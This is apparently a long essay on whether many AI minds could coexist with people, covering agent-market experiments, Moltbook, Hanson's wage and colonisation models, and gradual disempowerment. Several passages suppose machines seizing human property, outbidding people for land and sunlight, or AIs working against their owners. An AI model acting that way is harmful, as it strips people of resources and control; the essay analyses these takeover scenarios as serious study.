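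Small advantages can matter far more than they should in bigger markets. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents buy and sell. The best models came close to the ideal result with perfect search, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good product. In such a market, a seller with slightly faster computers could take nearly everything. That would be a poor reason for a singleton to emerge, though, because buyers could prevent it by waiting for a second offer.

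Agents have been less formidable outside simulations. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five real businesses at the end of November 2026 for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours without human help. Together, the fifteen businesses made twelve sales and lost $2,742, though three days is too short to judge a business. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first by selling nothing and spending little. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum et al., 2026) found that agents in a simulated economy of small firms often went bankrupt through ordinary failures to coordinate with each other.

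### Who was talking on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit but for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and for a few weeks seemed to be a society of machine minds. Its agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and wrote manifestos against humanity. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each.

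Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish what agents posted on their own from what their owners prompted. The software behind most agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores well above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which suggested that a person was prompting them. None of the six themes that had attracted the most attention, including consciousness and the crustacean religion, started with an agent that posted at clearly regular intervals. Four accounts, probably one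 person's scripts, wrote nearly a third of the comments, almost all of them on a single day.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. An agent may post irregularly for technical reasons, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing scores. Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown, but Li says in one place that the human-prompted agents came back first and in another that the scheduled ones did. An agent that posts regularly isn't necessarily independent either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that specify what each agent should believe, how it should speak and when it should post.

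The agents on Moltbook hardly formed a society. In Li's data, agents reciprocated comments on their posts about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent on human networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued, and that firm limits in their instructions changed their behaviour overnight while gentler guidance had little effect. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that they barely adapted to each other and that no agent kept its influence for long. The absence of lasting leaders is little evidence of a multipolar society, because Moltbook had nothing for agents to lead or own.

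De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October and counted 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week, but fewer than a tenth as many were active in later weeks. Posts lost attention much as they do on human sites, with a ten-hour-old post getting new comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. So some crowd patterns appear even when the members take little notice of each other.

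Moltbook also makes it harder to say what counts as "many". *AGIs as collectives* suggests treating a large number of cooperating copies as one intelligence. Most of the Moltbook agents ran on a few companies' models, and *Form Without Function* attributes their similar tone and vocabulary to those models. The companies could have changed how the whole population talked by updating the models.

### How close the leaders are

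The leading developers are still close enough to catch up with each other, at least at running vending machines. By late September 2026, OpenAI's best score on Vending-Bench 2 was $15,515, from GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's best was $11,182, and the best from Elon Musk's Grok was $10,537. Grok 4.3 had earned only $35, but its successors caught up within months, as Hanson would expect if ideas leak. Developers don't always improve with each release, since Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5.

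But one of the two steadily growing projects in the worked example would also have OpenAI's lead of 40 to 50 per cent after eight to ten months, so a single set of scores can't distinguish a close race from the start of a runaway. Dollars earned from a simulated machine are also a rough measure of capability, because people will buy only a limited number of drinks.

None of these experiments lets a mind do the things that would make it a singleton. An agent in the Arena can't redesign itself, buy more computers to run more copies, inspect a rival's goals or seize a rival's bank account. The results show how today's models behave when somebody else enforces the rules, but they are a poor guide to how minds that could change those rules would behave.

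More useful evidence would come from inside the AI companies. If the runner-up stays six months behind while progress speeds up, its position is getting worse, so the lag has to be compared with the doubling time. It would also help to know how much more a company's best unreleased model speeds up its research than the models on sale speed up its rivals' research. A convincing demonstration that two AIs can verify each other's goals would be better evidence about merging than many more examples of cartels.

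Even good evidence could settle the question only by showing that many minds would not stay many. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might last forever, whereas a world of many powers can always turn into one later. If the chance of that change were 1 per cent a year, and no singleton ever broke up, the chance of having one after a century would be about 63 per cent.

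## Could people live beside faster and richer minds?

Having many machine minds in the world doesn't help people if none of those minds leaves room for them. Banks, Stross and Rajaniemi each let some people survive, but on very different terms. In the Culture, people live on gifts from the Minds. In *Accelerando*, the machine economy prices people out, and they flee to the outer planets, where they are free but have almost nothing to sell. In Rajaniemi's inner solar system, most minds are somebody's property, but these slaves have work because the ban on dragons keeps human minds useful.

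People who lived on gifts would have support only as long as the givers wanted to provide it. They would be safer if they could earn a living, or if they owned enough to live on and could keep it.

### Hot dogs and horses

The usual economic argument that people could earn a living is *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives an example with two imaginary countries.

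| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to have 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. So it makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, which saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

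If machines take Freedonia's place, people should still have something useful to do. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts this but argues that people may not flourish, because the market may set a very low price for their work. If a machine does ten human-hours of work for one dollar, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents an hour for the same work. A person who works ten hours a day then earns at most a dollar, and starves if the cheapest day's food costs three, even though comparative advantage still holds. The hot dog example hides this problem because it assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work earned less than their hay cost.

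But the machine's price might not stay at a dollar. Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages will approach what the computing power needed to replace a worker could earn elsewhere. That could be a good wage if the computing power is much more valuable in other uses.

Growing food takes land and sunlight that machines can also use. Suppose crops turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food, solar panels turn 20 per cent into electricity, and a person and a machine doing the same job each use 100 watts. The field that feeds the person could then power twenty machines. If landowners charge as much for farmland as they could get for land used for solar power, a wage equal to one machine's power bill buys a twentieth of the person's food, however expensive land becomes. The worker can live on a wage that matches the machine's total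 cost only if its hardware is expensive too.

*What about the horses* argues that people will do better than horses did. AIs may not be perfect substitutes for people in the way engines were for horses. People can also use new technology and own capital, and those who own AIs will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make. This last point depends on who the owners are and what they like, since a rich person may want a human waiter but a machine spending its own money probably won't.

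### What copying does to wages

Robin Hanson described another way for wages to fall in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). In his example, an uploaded contract lawyer considers whether to make a copy of herself. She agrees if the copy can borrow the money to buy a computer and could earn enough, after paying for it, to have a life worth living. Lawyers who think like this will keep copying themselves until pay falls to the lowest they will accept. Even if most uploads dislike the idea, a few willing ones are enough to fill the profession. The number of lawyers grows, but many of the original ones lose their jobs.

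At first, the lowest wage uploads will accept depends on what they want from life. Hanson expected this to change quickly, because lenders would favour uploads who ask for little, and those uploads would soon outnumber the rest. Pay would then fall towards the cost of running an upload. He didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because some comforts make workers more productive. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), as Slate Star Codex explains, subsistence means the rent on enough hardware to run one upload, or "em". An em on that income might still enjoy a virtual penthouse, but a person competing for the same job needs physical housing.

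Copies might not even keep their wages. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies, as happens to the victims of Rajaniemi's gogol pirates. He later said he saw no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, since threats of pain work badly for creative jobs. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on the website Econlib (2016) that the research behind this claim covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, like gogols, couldn't quit, and they built him a bomb quickly.

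#### Wages rise before they fall

In October 1998, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, showed how machines could raise human wages for a long time and then ruin them. His simplest model gives the economy's total output as

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents show how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of H, the work people do, and U, the work of machines intelligent enough to replace them.

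To begin with, intelligent machines cost more than they would earn, so U is zero. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and the wage, αY/H, rises with output per person. Eventually an intelligent machine becomes cheap enough to pay for itself. Investors then keep buying until one more machine earns only what it costs to own, which is

(interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the machine.

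A person can't earn more than it costs to rent a computer that does the same work, so with a steady interest rate, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

Hanson used numbers he considered conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years and a human population that grows 1.5 per cent a year.

| | Before machines replace workers | Afterwards |
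|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise by about 2.8 per cent a year | halve every two years |

At these rates, a wage of $32 an hour drops to $1 in ten years, while the world economy grows about ninetyfold. If a family kept a fixed share of the world's capital, its income from that capital would also grow ninetyfold. To keep that share, it would have to keep reinvesting, because a family that spends all its income owns a shrinking share of the total.

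In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. Even so, Hanson calculated that machines could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three quarters in only four years. He also allowed for jobs that customers want a human to do, perhaps for the status of having a real person serve them. If enough wealthy customers keep this preference for human labour to earn 5 per cent of output, down from 25 per cent, wages start to rise again with the economy, which now doubles every 27 months.

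In 1998, Hanson projected from past growth that the world economy would switch to doubling every one or two years, with a median date of around 2025. He warned that this estimate was very uncertain, and the economy isn't growing anywhere near that fast. Caplan thinks it never will, because building permits, scarce resources and many other bottlenecks would slow it down. In the model, wages fall because computers get cheaper, while people with property prosper because the economy grows. If Caplan is right about growth but computers can still replace workers, people could lose their wages without getting much in return.

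### Living on property

Hanson concluded that people should own assets. In 1994 he advised readers to save more, spread their savings widely, and look for ways to exchange some of their future wages for other assets. In *The Age of Em* he calls it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans will become "the retirees of this new world".

Hanson's post *Prefer law to values* compares the future to a country one might retire to. Retirees live on property, which is worth nothing to them if a stronger party can take it. The post explains why robots might not take people's property. As long as the law robots need for dealing with each other also covers people, a robot that weakens it to rob a person puts its own property at risk too. Guive's *The case for AI property rights* compares this reasoning to Martin Niemöller's poem about people who failed to speak up when the Nazis came for others, since an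 AI that helps to expropriate humans may be the next to lose its property.

Hanson had made a similar point in 1994 by asking why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall ones. His answer was that they know blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Revolts are more common among groups that live apart, so he opposed banishing uploads to space or treating them as property. But a general fear of disorder isn't enough to protect weaker groups. European settlers enforced contracts among themselves while they took land from Native Americans.

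Salib and Goldstein (2026) would deliberately bring AIs under human law. They argue that current law traps people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other. They would give AIs the basic private rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, so that AIs would have something to lose in a war. But machines in *Accelerando* acquire much the same rights through shell companies, and people still end up with nowhere to live. Property law protects what people already own, but richer machines can still outbid them for what they need to buy, such as water for a farm.

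Ken MacLeod's trilogy *The Corporation Wars* (2016–17) centres on machine law. Around a distant star, companies made entirely of software hold mining claims and settle disputes through law firms that are also AIs. Two robots working for rival companies, Seba and Rocinante, become conscious while trying to predict each other's actions in a dispute over a claim, and they no longer want owners. The law treats them as faulty equipment, and the law firms send revived human soldiers to deal with them. The soldiers are also software, and are serving sentences for crimes they committed before they died. MacLeod's machines have contracts, courts and lawyers, as Hanson would wish, but none of these protects a mind that the law doesn't count as a person. People living beside such machines would be protected only as long as the law counted them as persons.

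#### A year is a long time

Slate Star Codex describes how even an em could retire on its savings. Suppose it costs $100 a year to run an em at normal speed. An em with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of that speed for ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1 per cent interest. It would experience about one week every twenty years. Much faster minds could start a war and destroy its computer before it noticed anything wrong.

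Biological people would also be slow, comfortable and dependent on other minds keeping the peace. Caplan tried to put a number on the danger. In *The Age of Em*, ems live through millennia in one human year. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. If a human year contains about a hundred em generations, the chance that at least one of them does so is

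1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 per cent.

Over five years, the figure is about 92 per cent. Hanson replied that his book offered less reassurance than Caplan had read into it. He said the whole age of em might last only a year or two of human time, and that he could say little about what came next.

Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation decides afresh whether to rob people. Laws tend to get harder to overturn the longer they last, because more arrangements come to depend on them, so the risk might fall from one generation to the next. But to keep the risk below 1 per cent per human year, each generation's chance of robbing people would have to be about one in ten thousand.

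### A favour worth $77

In a 2024 post, Yudkowsky argued against the optimistic view that superintelligent machines will leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine with no interest in people would have no reason to give up even that small amount of sunlight.

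People could offer to buy the sunlight, but the machine would have to want what they offered in exchange and be unable to get it more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77.

As Yudkowsky himself says, the argument shows only that the size of the solar system won't save people from machines that don't care about them. If a machine cared even slightly, it would help a great deal that sparing people takes so few of its resources. Banks's Minds would give up that much without hesitation. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault would go broke before he could pay for three billion different $77 favours, and that far more than three billion are possible, so a machine would need a particular reason to choose sparing people.

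Hanson's retirees have a different answer, which relies on property rights. Although Arnault doesn't give strangers $77, he also leaves their own money alone, partly because courts would object if he took it. If people own their sunlight, the machine has to buy it from them. But nobody currently owns the light on its way to Earth, and a farmer's title deeds don't cover someone building a shell closer to the Sun. For property rights to protect people, the law would have to cover such shells before anyone was able to build one.

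Yudkowsky's argument also requires only one mind that wants all the sunlight, however many others might be satisfied with a few gigawatts. The same objection applies to the human refuges in *Accelerando*, which last only if every machine that could reach Saturn either leaves it alone or meets resistance. If there were a hundred such machines, and each independently had a 98 per cent chance of being content with what it has, the chance that all of them would be content is about 13 per cent.

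Other machines might stop one that tried to consume Saturn, because success would make it more dangerous to them. But they could also protect themselves by each taking a share, as Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves in the eighteenth century by dividing up Poland. Stross never promised that the refuges would last, so the objection applies less to the novel than to the view that it is a model of a fairly nice takeoff.

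### When institutions no longer need people

The legal defence also assumes that courts and governments will keep protecting human property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they may stop, even if no machine ever tries to seize power.

In their account, institutions serve people largely because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it. A government that ruins its people therefore also ruins itself, and one that orders soldiers to shoot protesters has to worry that they will refuse. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and staffs the army, these pressures disappear. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring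 the results.

No one has to intend this outcome. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, citizens who once supported the state through their taxes would rely on it for food. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. Stross's characters go through relative disempowerment first, then absolute.

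Their main evidence is the *rentier state*, which gets its money from oil or other rents instead of taxing its citizens, and so can often ignore them. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Norway still needs people to teach its children and serve in its army, though, so it doesn't show what would happen to a state that didn't need its people at all.

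#### Who gets the money?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if AIs don't earn wages, all the income must go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AIs do earn wages, they may stay poor, because cheap copying could push their pay down to subsistence, as in Hanson's result. The post therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power. It doubts that they would then lose it too, unless their AIs were working against them. The leaders of a few companies and countries could see the danger coming, with honest AIs to warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

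Most people might find a world with a few human owners little better than one with none. *Also very rough response*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, adds that even the owners may have less control than they think. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power smoothly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power knowing this, which looks more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual drift.

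If everyone becomes a retiree, a single failure of the law could be fatal. A worker who loses her savings can keep working, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This point, also from the discussion, is a good answer to the claim that nothing would change because property has always depended on the state.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for leaving out conflict. They describe forces that make the problem worse but none that counter it, as though people wouldn't organise to prevent a disaster. The expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective as AI takes over policing and surveillance, so much depends on whether people act while governments still need them. Stross's characters mostly don't act; they are busy adapting,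 and many are getting rich.

### What wages, ownership and law could show

Pay in jobs that AI can do from start to finish would be better evidence than rising average pay, because wages in Hanson's model rise for a long time before they fall. If Hanson is right, pay in those jobs should start to fall with the price of computing. If *What about the horses* is right, people should keep finding work that pays better as AI spreads. Office jobs may provide the first test, since *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that manual work could take longer to automate than mental work.

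New kinds of work could greatly increase labour's share of income. In the model used in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), that share ends up at about 40 per cent if automation creates few new tasks for people and about 60 per cent if it creates many. These figures are not forecasts, but they can help us decide what to measure.

The main question about ownership is whether ordinary households keep a steady share of capital as wages shrink. If they do, Hanson's retirees are possible. If a few people own nearly everything, the critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* are right about where the money goes, and most people will depend on those few owners. In the simulation, foreign owners of AI models who reinvest their profits in the country that uses the models end up with about 70 per cent of its capital, so ownership of the models deserves particular attention. *Gradual Disempowerment*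 also proposes measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and tracking how much AIs spend without supervision. A rise in these figures would weaken the claim that all income must end up with people.

Legal evidence is harder to collect, because the test comes when a powerful party would gain by breaking the rules. Hanson's argument would look stronger if AI agents took their disputes with each other to the same courts that people use, and if those courts ruled for people against the owners of large AI systems and got their rulings enforced. It would look weaker if agents moved to faster private systems that people couldn't enter, since they could then abandon the human courts without endangering their own contracts. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special corporations for AI agents, relies on people keeping the power to vote, regulate and redistribute.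 Governments that get much of their revenue from a few AI companies would offer an early test of whether people keep that power. If those governments cut services or ignored election results more readily than governments that rely on taxes on wages and sales, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument with evidence from AI instead of from oil.

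## Would fast minds trade and spread between stars?

In the last chapter of Stross's *Accelerando*, some of the refugees live in a spinning diamond cylinder about ten light years from the ruins of Earth. The Vile Offspring, the machines that drove them out, haven't followed. Manfred explains that minds that advanced rarely explore because of a "bandwidth gap". A mind that leaves can exchange very little data with the others around its home star, and the economy there changes while it is away. Amber returns from her own expedition to find that she is bankrupt and that nobody will sell her laser power for her ship on credit.

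### How far away the neighbours are

Suppose a mind thinks a million times as fast as a person, so that it lives through about eleven and a half days in every second. The wait it experiences while a signal travels one way is

(distance ÷ speed of light) × 1,000,000.

| Distance | Light takes | The mind waits |
|---|---|---|
| 18 kilometres | 60 microseconds | 1 minute |
| Straight through the Earth | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours |
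| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Sun to the Earth | 8.3 minutes | 16 years |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

These figures support Stross's argument, but they also raise a problem for it. A signal would take 32 subjective years to cross a Matrioshka brain as wide as Earth's orbit, so minds that need quick answers couldn't share one economy there either. They would live in clusters a few kilometres wide, and any one cluster would find it hard to govern the rest. If the minds can accept a 32-year delay to get more sunlight, the distance to another star only means a much longer delay of the same kind.

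A software traveller can pause during the trip, but it misses the growth it would have shared in at home. In Hanson's 1998 model of machine labour, the economy doubles every 18 months. A probe at a tenth of the speed of light, about the most that Amber's ship can manage on its way back, takes 42 years to reach the nearest star. In that time, the money spent on the probe could have doubled 28 times at home, growing to about 270 million times the original sum, a return few colonies could match.

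Growth this fast can't last, though. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and the Sun gives out 4 × 10^26, so if energy use doubled along with output, the economy would need the whole Sun after 44 doublings, or 66 years. Better computers would only delay the limit. Once the economy reached it, investment at home would earn very little, and an untouched star would be far more attractive. One of Stross's politicians predicts that the Vile Offspring will eat the solar system and then slow down, but by this reasoning they would start to leave at that point.

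### It only takes one

Readers raised other objections in the LessWrong discussion that Stross joined. The original poster found it hard to believe that nobody would send out a self-copying probe, or that nobody would choose, like the Pilgrims, to rule a small empire elsewhere rather than live in the slums of a crowded star. A single launch could be enough to spread probes across the galaxy. If each probe flies ten light years at a tenth of light speed and then spends four centuries building successors, its descendants cross the galaxy in about five million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

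Copying also weakens the claim that leaving means falling behind. Manfred's grandson Sirhan plans to put one copy of himself in an archive, send another exploring and keep a third at home to raise a family. The explorer may come back poor and out of date, as Amber did, but the copy at home won't have fallen behind.

*Accelerando* contains exceptions. The alien "routers" that Amber's crew visit copy themselves and have spread from one brown dwarf, a kind of failed star, to the next. Amber guesses that some early corporation built them to catch naive civilisations. Manfred points to distant galaxies where somebody seems to have mined the stars for metal, and says that whoever did it "did get out and go places". So Stross's claim is about what most civilisations do, and the refugees are safe only if the exceptions stay far away.

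Another reader doubted that short-sightedness would stop minds from spreading to other stars, even if every mind cared only about the next moment. A mind could buy a claim to a distant star because it expects to sell the claim a moment later to another mind, which expects to do the same, and so on until a probe arrives. Similarly, an eighty-year-old forester can profit from saplings by selling the young forest.

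The chain works only if each buyer will accept a very low return. If buyers want 1 per cent per subjective year, a star 4.2 million subjective years away is worth about one part in 10^18,000 of its eventual value. But no economy could keep paying 1 per cent for that long, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Once growth stops and returns fall close to zero, the distant star is worth buying. The chain also needs courts that last. By the ninth decade of the novel, Economics 2.0 is becoming obsolete, and a claim recorded under it may not be valid under the system that replaces it.

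### Burning the cosmic commons

If some minds leave, those who stay cannot control what happens at the frontier. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what kind of colonist would eventually live there. He assumed that colonists want different things, that nobody can restrain them, that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and that technology has stopped improving.

A colony in his model grows until it has resources R to spend on "seeds", each of which costs C. If only one seed in A survives the journey, the average number of daughter colonies is

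G = R ÷ (C × A).

At the front, G has to be 1. If it were 2, some colonists could launch earlier with fewer seeds, still replace themselves, and get ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would then become the front, and this would repeat until no colony could launch earlier and still replace itself. A frontier colony might therefore use everything it has to launch a trillion seeds, of which one survives.

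Toughness matters a great deal in such a race. Halving the danger a seed faces per light year raises its odds of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million, so Hanson calculated that a million of these tougher seeds would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

He also found that colonists shouldn't launch until growth at home begins to slow, which agrees with the rough calculation above. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of talking to the neighbours or building anything large. They could leave a quiet region full of unused resources, including an overlooked planet like Earth.

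These results depend on many generations of competition. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops. A civilisation that sends probes over very long distances needs few generations and limited resources, so selection has less time to work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. A singleton could forbid the race, at least if it formed before anyone left.

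#### Grabby aliens

In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors published a different model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. It assumes that life must get through several very unlikely steps before it can build a civilisation. With n such steps, the chance of finishing them by time t grows as t^n, so if n is 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Many stars will last hundreds of times as long as the Sun, or longer, so most civilisations should appear far in the future, and humanity looks strangely early.

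"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity appeared early because "grabby" civilisations are filling up the universe. These expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so any other civilisation has to evolve while there is still empty space. The paper estimates n, the number of hard steps in the evolution of advanced life, from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear from humanity's own date. It infers from the empty sky that they expand at close to the speed of light, because light from such a civilisation would reach an observer only shortly before the civilisation itself. It concludes that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that our descendants might meet one in 200 million to two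 billion years.

The 2021 grabby aliens model would still work if Stross were right about nearly every civilisation, because it allows thousands of quiet civilisations for each grabby one. It conflicts more directly with Hanson's 1998 paper, in which colonists might already have passed Earth and left the stars looking untouched. In the 2021 model, colonised territory has to look different, because otherwise we couldn't infer the colonists' speed from an empty sky. Each model explains why we see no aliens, so we can't use that fact to choose between them.

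### Paying for a colony

Stross returned to the subject of colonisation, this time by much slower minds. *Russell Letson reviews Charles Stross* (2013) describes *Saturn's Children* (2008), in which space is too harsh for human bodies but not for robots. Humanity has died out, and its robot successors are very much like people but more durable. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007) quotes Stross's view that star colonies, if they ever happen, won't lead to mass emigration and trade with the old home as earlier colonies did. That left him with the problem of who would pay for the colonies.

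Stross answered it in *Neptune's Brood* (2013), set in the same universe thousands of years later. P2P Foundation's *Charles Stross on Slow, Fast, and Very Long-Term Cryptocurrencies* reprints his notes on the novel. A starship costs about as much as a whole solar system produces in a year and travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so even Alpha Centauri is more than four centuries away. No physical goods are worth shipping that far. Robots who want to travel send their minds by laser to a colony that builds them new bodies.

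They use three kinds of money. Fast money is ordinary cash, medium money is tied up in long-lived property such as buildings and space elevators, and slow money is a digital currency backed by the debts of new colonies. Anyone can copy a digital coin, so a bank might send the same one to two stars, and neither recipient would find out for years. To prevent this, each payment needs the signature of a third bank, which can refuse to sign for a coin that has already been spent. The third bank is in another star system, and both parties have to aim a laser at its star to reach it, so it is hard for either to fake the reply.

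In this example, banks A, B and C are in three star systems, each ten light years from the other two. Bank A sends a coin to bank B, and it arrives in year 10. B forwards the details to C, which receives them in year 20. C checks its records and signs, and its answer reaches B in year 30. The coin has moved ten light years in thirty years, which is a third of the speed of light.

The laws of physics don't require Stross's upper limit of a third of light speed. If C were one light year from B, the same payment would take twelve years and travel at five sixths of light speed. The limit holds if notaries have to be about as far away as the customers are from each other, which may be a sensible rule against fraud.

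Slowness is also useful because, as Strange Horizons explains, a currency that can't move quickly can't collapse before its distant owners hear that something is wrong. *Stross, Charles. Neptune's Brood* (2016) questions whether something that circulates so little is money at all, and suggests that the idea's value may lie in how interestingly it fails under closer examination.

#### Interest over centuries

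A new colony starts out owing an enormous sum. The easiest way to pay is to found colonies of its own and issue money against *their* debts, "passing the liability ever onward into the deep future", in a phrase of the narrator's that Los Angeles Review of Books' *Neptune's Brood by Charles Stross* quotes. At 2 per cent a year, a debt grows by a factor of

1.02^100 ≈ 7.2

in a century. Over the 437 years it takes to reach Alpha Centauri, it grows about 5,700 times. If the ship cost one year's output of the parent system, the colonists would owe 5,700 years' output on the day they landed.

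Slow money therefore has to pay almost no interest. At the novel's rate of 0.001 per cent a year, a debt grows by only 0.3 per cent in three centuries and takes about 69,000 years to double, although the narrator says the interest "really racks up over a few centuries". If Stross meant a rate of 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, the debt would grow by about a third in three centuries.

Interest this low makes sense only if lenders have no better investments. In *Financing Starships*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that the novel's star systems still have plenty of room to grow, so investing at home should easily return more than building starships. The robots also keep inventing things, so launching a ship that will be obsolete long before it arrives is wasteful. He thought shares in future colonies couldn't repay the original investors, and that the money would have to come mainly from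 selling passage to people in crowded systems. Those passengers could pay where the ship was built, so nobody would need a special currency.

A reader replied that rich people buy empty land outside a growing city decades before they can build on it, even while the centre has vacant lots. Another noted that, unlike a Ponzi scheme, slow money leaves inhabited worlds behind if it collapses. Both points are fair, but the landowner expects the land to gain more than a bond would, and to beat a bond at 2 per cent, the colony has to grow in value more than 5,700-fold.

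The economist Paul Krugman worked out a basic theory of trade between stars as a joke in 1978, and a journal published it 32 years later. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, Krugman (2010) asks how to charge interest on cargo that travels close to the speed of light, when clocks on the ship run slow. The answer is to use the clocks at home. Suppose a round trip at nine tenths of light speed takes a century by those clocks, but only about 44 years on board. At an interest rate of about 2% a year, a merchant who used the ship's clock would expect to need 2.4 times the original investment to break even, but the same money in a bond at home would have grown to 7.2 times its original value. Krugman also proved that competition would equalise interest rates on two planets that trade, provided that investors can forecast prices perfectly.

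Krugman joked in 2013, while reading an advance copy of *Neptune's Brood*, that the whole literature on interstellar trade was his own paper. The paper's reasoning also applies to fast minds. To a mind running a million times as fast as a person, a century feels like a hundred million years, but its bond still pays whatever the home economy earned in that century. Faster thinking raises the return only if it makes the economy grow faster.

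### What would keep them at home

Physics imposes the delay between stars and limits how long a single star can support rapid growth, so fast minds have a good reason to stay at home for some decades. After that, Stross's argument depends on what the minds want. A mind that lives for conversation and trade might never leave, but one that wants as much matter as possible loses nothing by waiting, and could switch itself off until the probe arrives. Hanson's frontier doesn't require the minds to start with any particular desire. It requires some variety among them, enough time, and at least one that leaves.

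A rule against leaving would be hard to enforce. Amber's ship carries a payload of about ten grams. At a tenth of the speed of light, the payload has about 4.5 trillion joules of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in an hour and a quarter. The launch would take many times more energy because of the sail and the inefficiency of the lasers, and a watchful government might notice the beam. But it would have to notice every beam, and each mind has more spare power than all of humanity uses now.

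## How the needs of a story distort its picture of the future

In *Accelerando*, the Vile Offspring don't follow the refugees to their new star. If they did, the book would have no last chapter. Stross gives economic reasons why they stay behind, but he also needed them to, because a novel must have characters readers can understand. Vinge, Banks and Rajaniemi had the same problem.

### Characters cleverer than their author

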